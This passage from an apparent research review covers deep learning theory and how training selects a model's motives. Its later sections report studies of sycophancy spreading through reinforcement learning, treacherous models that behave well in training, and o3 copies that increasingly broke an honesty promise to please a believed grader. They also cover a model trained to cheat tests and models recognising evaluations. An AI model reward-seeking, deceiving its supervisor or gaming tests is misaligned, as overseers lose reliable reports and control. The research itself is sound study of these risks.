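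This answers the experiment well, but we can apply it only after training, by compressing the resulting network. It doesn't predict that gradient descent will find a compressible network. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object to the common explanation that deep learning generalises because it prefers simple solutions. Classical theory proves that a small class of hypotheses generalises, but no theorem connects an individual network's simplicity with generalisation in the same way. The bound with P(h) holds for any prior, including one that favours complicated networks, so the preference for simplicity is an extra assumption about the world. Every bound so far also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so none covers an AI that meets situations unlike its training.

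### Networks that theorists can solve exactly

Simon and colleagues want researchers to build a physics-like theory called learning mechanics by solving simple cases exactly, taking limits, looking for regularities, and checking everything by experiment. Their main solved case is the deep linear network, a neural network without the nonlinear steps. It multiplies the input by one matrix after another (y = W₂W₁x for two layers), so a single matrix could compute the same output. Training is still nonlinear because the error depends on products of weights.

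Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole course of this training. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent directions, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The singular value s of a direction measures how strong the link is. If u is how much of the link the network has learned so far, then

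τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Learning is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Take one direction with singular value 4 and another with singular value 1, and let u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1:

| Time | Learned, s = 4 | Learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
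| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 52% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the strong link almost completely before it learns much of the weak one. If we stop training at time 2, it will have learned little besides the strong link.

The formula assumes very small steps, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and a special starting point from which the directions don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that it also closely approximates linear networks with small random starting weights. It roughly fitted a nonlinear network on the same task too, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, later experiments have often found that nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones, so at least the qualitative pattern carries over.

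For this toy model, the theory meets all three standards of understanding. It predicts the average error, predicts which function training will reach, and guarantees that at time 2, for any input of length 1, the output is within 0.95 of the fully trained network's output. But it can do this because a short list of singular values describes the whole network.

The other main solved case is linear in the weights instead of the inputs. Suppose training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀. Then, to a good approximation,

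f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

and the result of training depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This number tells us how far a training step that raises the output for x′ will also raise it for x. If there is just one training example, x₁ with target y₁, the trained network's output for a new input x is

f(x; θ₀) + [K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] · (y₁ − f(x₁; θ₀))

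So if K(x, x₁) is half of K(x₁, x₁), the output for x moves half as far as the output for x₁. With many examples, the fraction becomes a matrix calculation that statisticians call kernel regression. We can calculate which weight setting training will reach, out of all those that fit the data, and what the network will then output for any input. Given the structure of the data, theorists can also accurately predict the average error on new examples.

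The approximation works only if the network's features stay the same during training. The random starting weights fix these features, which are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), and training changes only how the network combines them. Real networks develop new features as they train, and the kernel theory often greatly overestimates how many examples they need.

Even proving that real networks beat the kernel is hard. In lecture slides on open problems, *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky calls the kernel the only general tool available. One of the few existing proofs covers a two-layer network that learns to multiply the first two entries in a list of positive and negative numbers, all of equal magnitude. The proof fails if the network has to multiply three entries or if its weights are initialized in the standard way. The question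 is still open for the networks people use in practice.

The kernel may be more relevant to alignment than this suggests. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning, and developers use fine-tuning for much of their alignment work. In principle, a kernel could predict how correcting a model's behavior in one situation would affect its behavior in others. But it would have to be the kernel of the pretrained network, so the theory would not explain what the network learned in pretraining.

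### Lazy and rich training

What decides whether features change? Surprisingly, a large part of the answer is how the network scales its output. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = n^(−c) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where φ is the nonlinear function and c is a number that the designer picks. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. If every neuron's term changes by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by n^(−c) × n × δ, so δ has to be about n^(c−1).

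With c = ½, which keeps the output of a random network at a sensible size, each neuron in a layer of 10,000 needs to change by only about 0.01. In an infinitely wide layer the neurons don't change at all, and the kernel theory is exact. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, where c = 1, each neuron has to change by about 1 however wide the layer is, so the features change.

The same thing happens in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the larger network's output, its neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions the three-neuron network used. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

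The two runs differed in only one number, and theory correctly predicts that training selects a different kind of network in each. But knowing that features will change falls far short of knowing which features a language model will acquire.

These results also depend on the assumption that findings about infinite networks carry over to finite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a real network would approximate an infinite one, much as engineers approximate a continuous fluid by solving its equation on a grid of points. Its finite size would reduce the compute it needs but otherwise only make it worse. They say that little of the mathematical work on large models makes sense without this hypothesis, and that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. There are at least two candidate limits for depth, and it isn't clear which one matters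 more.

### A learning rate that transfers

The best example of transfer from small networks to large ones concerns the learning rate. Large networks are too expensive to train fifty times with different learning rates, but with the standard set-up, the best rate for a narrow network can't simply be reused on a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best rate for a simple image classifier shifted roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

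A tiny linear network is enough to show why. Let f(x) = (V · U)x, where V and U are lists of n random weights, with variance 1/n for the entries of V and 1 for those of U. After one training step with a learning rate of 1, the output is

f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

where θ is a number that depends on the data. U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. A network a hundred times wider therefore makes a jump a hundred times bigger. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would prevent the jump, but then other parts of a large network, such as the layer that turns words into lists of numbers, would hardly learn.

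Maximal update parameterisation, or muP, gives each layer its own scaling rule. In the example, muP starts the entries of V with variance 1/n², divides V's learning rate by n, and multiplies U's by n. The two troublesome terms become θ(U·U)/n and θn(V·V), each about θ at any width. With muP, the best learning rate for an image classifier of width 128 was also the best for one of width 8,192.

In a larger test, the researchers tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost 7% as much as the pretraining, and the new model did better overall than the published GPT-3 of the same size. (The comparison isn't completely clean, since the new model also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision.)

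This resembles the transfer that alignment researchers want, in that a result from a small system comes with a mathematical reason to expect it in a large one and a test that confirms it. However, it transfers only the position of an optimum, not the trained network's behaviour. *Tensor Programs V* explicitly says that the behaviour should not transfer, because nobody would need a wide network if a narrow one computed the same function. The best learning rate is a "coarse" variable that settles quickly as networks get wider, while the function is a "fine" detail that settles much more slowly. The paper left the reason for this difference as a puzzle.

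*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) splits the fall in a network's loss into the part that comes from a few dominant directions in each layer and the rest. In language models of different widths, the dominant part was nearly the same. It accounted for most of the fall, so it plausibly determines the best learning rate. The rest kept growing with width. The dominant part was associated with easy examples, and the rest with hard examples in the tail of the data. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about rare behaviour from small networks, although a hard example isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

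Ghosh and colleagues also built artificial tasks on which muP was no better than tuning the large network directly. In one, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so Kosoy's worry about behaviour that changes just beyond the last measurement applies even here. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for linear networks, and the convergence may be too slow to be useful.

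The standard explanation of muP is also in doubt. It assumes that the updates to a layer line up with the layer's inputs much more closely than the weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training language models. It fell to about 1 early in training, whatever the width. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, kept the learning rate transferable by cancelling muP's scaling. They got most of muP's benefit just by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites other research with similar findings.

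muP worked in large networks even though its main assumption soon failed there. This did little harm, because engineers can watch the loss throughout training and will notice a bad learning rate. It would be much more worrying if an alignment method worked despite a failed assumption. If a network behaves well for some reason other than the one in the theory, we can't use the theory to predict when it will stop behaving well, and we may have no measure like the loss to watch.

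### Explaining the scaling laws

The loss itself is remarkably predictable. For a given type of network, it falls as a power law in the amount of data, the number of weights and the computing power. With data as the bottleneck, for instance,

L(P) = L∞ + A · P^(−α)

where P is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the level that no amount of data can beat. If α is 0.1, ten times more data removes about a fifth of the excess loss. Developers estimate A and α from small training runs and use them to plan big ones.

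These are empirical laws, like Kepler's laws before Newton. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no theory could robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. They did mention recent progress by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), whose *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* covers the case where data is the bottleneck. The derivation is short:

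1. Tokens that are n places apart in a text are correlated, and the correlation fades with distance, roughly as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P. A model can therefore only learn to use context up to a length proportional to P^(1/2β).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).
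4. Putting the usable length into this last formula gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, γ is 0.325. If β were 1, a hundred times more text would let the model use ten times more context, and the excess loss would fall by slightly more than half. The predicted slopes closely matched those of two kinds of transformer, on both TinyStories and a set of Wikipedia articles, without being fitted to the learning curves.

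The theory depends partly on neural networks, since Cagnetta and colleagues had to train transformers to measure γ. It also assumes that a network quickly learns nearly everything within its usable context, which they expect to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods. It doesn't cover limits on network size or computing power, and both collections of text are tiny by the standards of current models. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies instead, but it doesn't explain why uncertainty in language follows a power law either.

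Even so, this is the step from correlation to mechanism that Kosoy found missing when she compared AI with climate science. But the mechanism is in the text, and the formula includes almost nothing about the network, so it doesn't help predict selection.

Theorists have also explained a regularity in the path the weights take during training. The sharpness λ is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In a bowl with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is above 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time. When researchers train a network on the full dataset at every step, its sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. This overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and equations that include this effect closely match the measured path in realistic networks. Researchers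 have not yet fully extended these equations to training on small random batches, which is how developers train language models.

### What is missing, and whether it matters

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory of this kind to solve within the next decade. Several are obstacles to using the theory in alignment. Deep linear networks can't learn nonlinear functions, and networks in the kernel regime don't learn features. Some solved models learn both, but each covers a special case, such as a two-layer network with quadratic neurons or a network that learns modular arithmetic. Nobody has a general solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear.

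A theory of natural data is missing too. The random-label experiment showed that any explanation must include the data, but mathematicians have only a partial description of real text and images, consisting of power laws, sparsity and some kind of hierarchy. Researchers also don't agree on what a feature is. Theorists of infinite width say a network learns features if its internal activations change at all during training. Interpretability researchers use the word for something more like "this sentence is sarcastic". Until somebody connects the two definitions, interpretability researchers won't learn much from theorems about feature learning.

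Other overviews of the field are no more optimistic about the current state of theory. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, calls the understanding of these models "disproportionately nascent". As late as November 2026, Huang and Deng wrote in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that practice has far outpaced theory.

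Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, likes Simon and colleagues' case but finds it much stronger on whether there will be some theory than on whether that theory will be broad or useful. In his view, learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics, which explains phenomena people already knew about. He grants that rules for scaling hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) are an exception, but he thinks researchers could have found them by experiment or with simple toy models. He considers toy models of how networks pack features together more productive than all of this theory. His deeper objection is that learning mechanics doesn't aim to discover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network.

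Chan is mostly right about usefulness, though a little harsh about muP. The linear example above contains much of the idea, and Kosson and colleagues could replace most of muP with a gentler start to training. But developers had been guessing the settings of large models from small ones for years, with mixed results, before they learned from the theory which quantities to hold fixed. Many open language models now use some version of muP, and *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends it to a newer type of network.

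Simon and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that today's networks are recent, many more researchers now work on the problem, experiments give quick feedback, and major sciences usually take decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are too complicated, and they reply that theories of small pieces can be useful long before anyone can explain the whole. A third is that we really need a theory of data, and they answer that we need a theory of learning as well. Chan similarly argues that a rock doesn't generalise, however much data you give it. Simon and colleagues also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory.

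These are reasonable defences of a research field, but the remark about other sciences is a reason to doubt that the theory will be ready in time. If the theory needs several more decades, or even the single decade they hope for, it could easily arrive after AGI.

They largely agree with Chan about whether the theory could explain particular networks, since they leave that job to mechanistic interpretability. They hope to help by giving its assumptions a rigorous basis. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and that only a few are active at once. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions are true, which would be valuable for alignment, but so far this is only a plan.

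### How the results measure up

The clearest successes are predictions of a few aggregate quantities, namely loss, sharpness and the best learning rate. Alignment claims would be about other averages, such as how often a model misleads its users.

Theorists can predict the exact function that training will select in linear networks and in the kernel regime. For rich networks, they know that features will change, and in special cases they know which ones. Simon and colleagues also point to signs that selection may be less arbitrary than it seems. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models improve. If this were true in general, results about one network would apply to many others, which would greatly help transfer. But how similar two networks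 appear depends a lot on the measure used, and the 278 pretraining runs from the opening section are evidence against a general pattern of similarity.

There are almost no mathematical predictions about rare behaviour, and the methods may be part of the reason. The theory of infinitely wide networks describes neurons as a population rather than individually. Even an accurate description of this kind could miss a dangerous behaviour that depended on a few dozen neurons out of millions.

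The most relevant of the ten open problems for alignment is whether training minimises some measure of complexity among the networks that fit the data, and if so, which one. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether an honest model is simpler than a treacherous one. To settle that for real networks, we would need to know which measure of complexity gradient descent minimises. Singular learning theory is closer to that question than anything in this section.

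## Theories of what training selects

Many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, a possibility that classical statistics usually ruled out by assumption. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has been developing for over two decades, starts from this fact. It describes Bayesian learning, in which new data shift probability from some weight settings to others, and it gives a formula for how a simple solution fares against a more accurate but more complex one.

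### The learning coefficient

The network f(x) = abx has only two weights. It multiplies its input by 6 if a = 2 and b = 3, if a = 1 and b = 6, or with any other pair whose product is 6. These pairs form a curve, and no amount of data could distinguish between the points on it. Statisticians call a model like this singular. Larger networks have far more of this freedom. If the weight on a neuron's output is zero, for instance, the weights on its inputs can take any values without affecting the result.

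A solution with more freedom takes up more room in the space of weights. To measure the room, we choose a small tolerance ε and find the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose there is one weight w, and the loss rises as w² when we move away from the best value, 0. To stay within ε, w can be at most ε^(1/2) from zero, so λ is ½. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the limit is ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the weight can move by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second.

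In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, every weight behaves like the first case and λ is d/2. We can therefore think of 2λ as the number of weights that a solution effectively uses. In a neural network, this number can be much lower than the actual number of weights. The two-weight network above has a λ of ½ instead of 1, because the loss changes only when we move across the curve. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it still works if we specify its weights imprecisely.

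### Accuracy against simplicity

The formula for choosing between solutions follows from this volume:

1. After n samples, Bayes' rule gives a weight setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is its average loss per sample.
2. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing.
3. The volume of settings within 1/n of the solution's loss is roughly n^(−λ).
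4. The solution and its surroundings get a total weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is the solution's own loss.

Taking minus the logarithm of that total gives the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and the solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The penalty for errors grows in proportion to the data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 10. B is less accurate but much simpler.

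| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 212 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,315 | B |
| 250,000 | 3,121 | 3,124 | A, narrowly |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | A |

At 100,000 samples, B is more probable by a factor of more than 10¹¹³, even though A fits the data better. The two draw level at just under 250,000, and the change is abrupt. With 5,000 samples fewer than that, B is about 10,000 times as probable as A, and with 5,000 more it is the other way round. Theorists call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. (The formula leaves out smaller terms and the luck of the sample, so the exact crossing point means little.)

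### How data can favour a dangerous solution

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They point out that most current alignment techniques work by changing the data a network learns from, for instance by fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour or rewarding answers that people prefer. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how it generalises, but developers control only the data.

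Now let A be the aligned solution and B a simpler, misaligned one. A might be "tell users the truth, tactfully, even if they won't like it" and B might be "agree with the user". The two usually give the same answer, so the difference in loss comes from the few examples in which the user is wrong. The developers' data favour honesty and A has the lowest loss, but B dominates until there are enough samples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that even a perfect specification of what we want is not enough.

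If the examples that separate the two solutions are ten times rarer, so that the difference in loss is 0.0002, the crossing point moves to about three million samples. If no example separates them, A never catches up, because only the difference in λ matters and B's advantage grows as n⁴⁰. A treacherous model that behaves perfectly throughout training fits this last case. Under this theory, the dispute between Cohen and Christiano about which model is simpler therefore becomes a question about which has the lower λ.

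It doesn't answer the question, though, because the example only assumes that B is the dangerous solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that because human values are complex, many sets of training data will have simplistic and dangerous alternatives to the intended solution. That is plausible for something like flattery but less clear for treachery, since Cohen may be right that the treacherous model is more complex. We can use the formula to work out what follows from two values of λ, but nobody has calculated those values for an honest and a treacherous version of a large language model.

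Even a very large training set doesn't guarantee that lower loss outweighs simplicity (lower λ). With ten trillion training tokens, a difference in loss of 0.002 would outweigh any difference in λ below about 670 million, if we treat tokens as independent samples, which they aren't. A network with hundreds of billions of weights could have solutions whose λ differs by more than that. Alignment training also uses far fewer examples than pretraining, which gives simplicity more influence.

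### Measuring λ in trained networks

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights w* and take many small random steps, with a pull towards lower loss and another back towards w*, and record how far the loss rises on average. The estimate is

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

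In an ordinary bowl with d dimensions, the average rise is d ln n / (2n), so the formula gives the correct value, d/2. In a flatter region the loss rises less, so the estimate is lower. Researchers call the result the local learning coefficient because it describes one solution and its neighbourhood.

Researchers at Timaeus have used this estimate to study small transformer language models as they train. These models learn in stages. They first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer runs of tokens, and later more complex skills, such as matching nested brackets or finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. The theory predicts something like this, because each stage replaces a simpler solution with a more accurate and more complex one.

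But stages of this kind are weak evidence for singular learning theory in particular. The deep linear networks of the previous section also learn strong patterns before weak ones, and the equations of gradient descent explain why without any Bayesian reasoning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite those networks to support the idea that data with "deep" and "shallow" patterns produce networks with correspondingly deep and shallow structures. That idea is probably right, but it is less specific than the free energy formula, and a network could develop from simple to complex for several reasons at once.

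### Gradient descent isn't Bayesian

The main objection to all this is the one Hubinger raised against Cohen's imitation algorithm. Gradient descent follows a single path through the space of weights, so it might never reach the most probable region or get stuck in a less probable one.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the Bayesian posterior, and that most of the theory's results apply only to Bayesian learning. In reply, they hypothesise that a network after t steps of training may resemble a Bayesian learner that has seen n samples, with n rising as t does. If so, training could favour the simple, misaligned solution for a while and then switch. They also say that researchers who used the theory to study real networks have found it a useful guide to how internal structure develops.

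The hypothesis can be useful before anyone has justified it. But it gives no way to convert samples into training steps, so we can't use the figure of 250,000 samples to predict when in a training run a network would become honest. The random seed also made a large difference in the 278 pretraining runs from the opening section. The posterior depends on the data and the architecture but not on the seed, so developers could at best use it to predict what proportion of their runs would go wrong.

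The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a list of open problems in this area. Its *Learning Theory* describes developers as building AGI by trial and error, "while hoping the attractor we hit is the one we want". An attractor is a state that training tends to settle into. AISI would like researchers to map the attractors, much as a phase diagram shows where a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The loss and the local learning coefficient could be two of the map's coordinates. Researchers would then need to find out which choices, such as the learning rate or the order of the data, lead to which attractor, and whether they can track the coordinates with little enough compute to intervene during a large run.

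One open problem is whether local learning coefficients measured during training can predict a sudden change in a model's honesty. An answer would turn the theory from a description of trained networks into an alignment tool. In another, AISI asks whether "susceptibilities", which measure how a network responds to a small change in its training data, could be used to find what change in the data would produce a desired change in behaviour. AISI also wants a version of Kosoy's simplicity prior that is feasible to compute, so that guarantees could apply to agents running on real hardware.

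For reinforcement learning, AISI knew of no earlier work on how attractors behave. The difficulty is that the data no longer stay fixed.

### Selection in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model learns only from what it already does at least occasionally, so the question is which of its existing behaviors will become more common.

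Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer part of it with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how natural selection shifts a population's average for some trait. They give every pair of a prompt and an answer a score s for some trait. For sycophancy, we could let s be 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The trait's level T is the average score. An update multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor ω, so the new level is the average of ωs under the old probabilities. Probabilities must still add up to 1, which means that ω averages 1. The change in the trait is therefore

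ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

For example, suppose 20% of answers are sycophantic, and an update makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The sycophantic share rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, which equals the four-point rise. This can happen even if the grader did not reward sycophancy, as long as sycophantic answers tended to have something else that it did reward. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

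The first test of the equation used a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where everything could be calculated exactly. A trait became more common if it was correlated with rewarded answers and less common if it was correlated with unrewarded ones, even though the reward did not depend on the trait itself. A trait that no answer had could not become more or less common.

Then they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they asked 512 questions with two different wrong hints and recorded how much the model's answers followed the hint. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This makes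 sense for a weak model, since copying a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The sum of the Price estimates over 100 updates closely matched the sycophancy measured in separate samples.

The match confirms less than it seems to, because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any update. Soubki and colleagues calculate ω by comparing the model's probabilities before and after the update, so they can estimate the change only once the update has happened. The test does show that a few samples are enough to account for a trait's spread, which would help developers monitor training. To forecast the spread, they would have to derive ω from the rewards before the update. In a neural network, that requires a theory of generalisation, because training on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

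Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning updates may be simple enough to forecast. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a rank-one part of the change in each weight matrix (a single column multiplied by a single row) recovers over 99% of the gains in reasoning performance. This part also changes almost linearly during training. But they measured performance, so the part they discarded could contain a change in the model's motives that didn't affect its performance.

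The trait in the Price equation can be anything that someone knows how to score, but motives are hard to score. A helpful answer doesn't show whether the model was trying to help the user or to please the grader. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence during training. These are closer to what alignment researchers want to know about. The Price equation covers internal traits too, but with an extra term, E[ωΔs], because an update can change how the network represents the trait. Soubki and colleagues made this term zero by training only the layers above the one they measured. Developers who train a whole network can't rely on this term being zero.

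### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research, known for testing models for deception, now concentrates on how such behaviour arises. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives as the reason that evaluations of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In December it published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

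Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced in at most 100 rounds, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick's maximum falls to 10 rounds, while the general strategy's stays at 1,000. Training can therefore select the general strategy even if it starts out much rarer than the trick.

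*Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy model, reward-seeking can dominate after training however improbable it is at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic axes. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by a fixed factor makes up for it. This result depends on the assumption that reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment also strengthens it in the others. If a model learned to please the grader separately in each environment, reward-seeking would lose its advantage.

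The starting model matters as well, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates with what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In the simplest case the model chooses among a few strategies, with probabilities that depend on one adjustable number per strategy. On average, an update then changes a strategy's number in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the strategy's current probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. If two strategies earn the same reward, but the model uses one of them 40% of the time and the other 4%, the common strategy's number rises ten times as fast. Whatever pretraining happened to make common therefore gets a head start. This could work in favour of alignment if developers can make good motives common before reinforcement learning starts.

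It also matters because sincerely trying to do what the user wants is another strategy that works in every environment. The argument from variety explains why training should favor general strategies over narrow tricks, but not which general strategy it will favor. Reward-seeking scores higher wherever the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, and the two strategies score the same where the grader is accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible results of the same training, and that they carry different risks.

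### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and an aligned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so researchers need a situation where the two behave differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created one by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given the same task. The more a model's behaviour follows whatever it believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking it is.

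Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. Some models did this, including one that reasoned it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. An early copy broke it 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

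A more capable model might simply be more responsive to anything it reads in the documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, on 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, later copies increasingly sided with the grader, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so greater responsiveness in general probably doesn't explain the shift towards the grader. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early copy break far fewer promises, perhaps just by drawing attention to honesty.

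Another experiment used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The method can therefore detect a tendency that researchers know is there.

The result for o3 fits the prediction about varied training but doesn't test it. The late copies had received more reinforcement learning than the early ones, and nobody changed the variety of the environments while keeping the amount of training the same. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, because companies are expanding reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation. They warn that adding more kinds of training example may not remove reward-seeking, since a competent reward-seeker would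 score perfectly on the new examples too.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. This was one person's project during a training course, and a single failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3. The two models differ in their pretraining and reinforcement learning, and any of these differences could be responsible. Results from toy models suggest that the variety of the environments and the motives present at the start should matter most, but nobody has yet measured either factor in both models and used it to predict which one would become a reward-seeker.

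## Calculating a network's behaviour from its weights

If we could calculate how a trained network will behave, we could check it for danger without knowing why training produced it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano leads, is looking for an algorithm that takes a network's weights and estimates how often the network will do a particular thing, without running it on sample inputs. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that such estimates would probably help even if reinforcement learning always produced models that try to please the grader, because developers would not be relying on training to select better motives.

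ARC describes a simple alignment plan that would use these estimates. Developers first build a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector can be slow, and might be a group of weaker models that investigates each output at length. The developers then search for the kinds of input that make catastrophes most common, and train the model to make catastrophes rare even on those inputs. At each step they need to know the probability of a catastrophe, which random tests can't measure if it is very small.

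Knowing something about a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold, and each condition holds for one output in a million. If we can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Measuring the conditions one at a time takes a few million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. A real network's structure would be far messier, so ARC wants an algorithm to use the explanation and doesn't expect people to understand it.

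### The matching sampling principle

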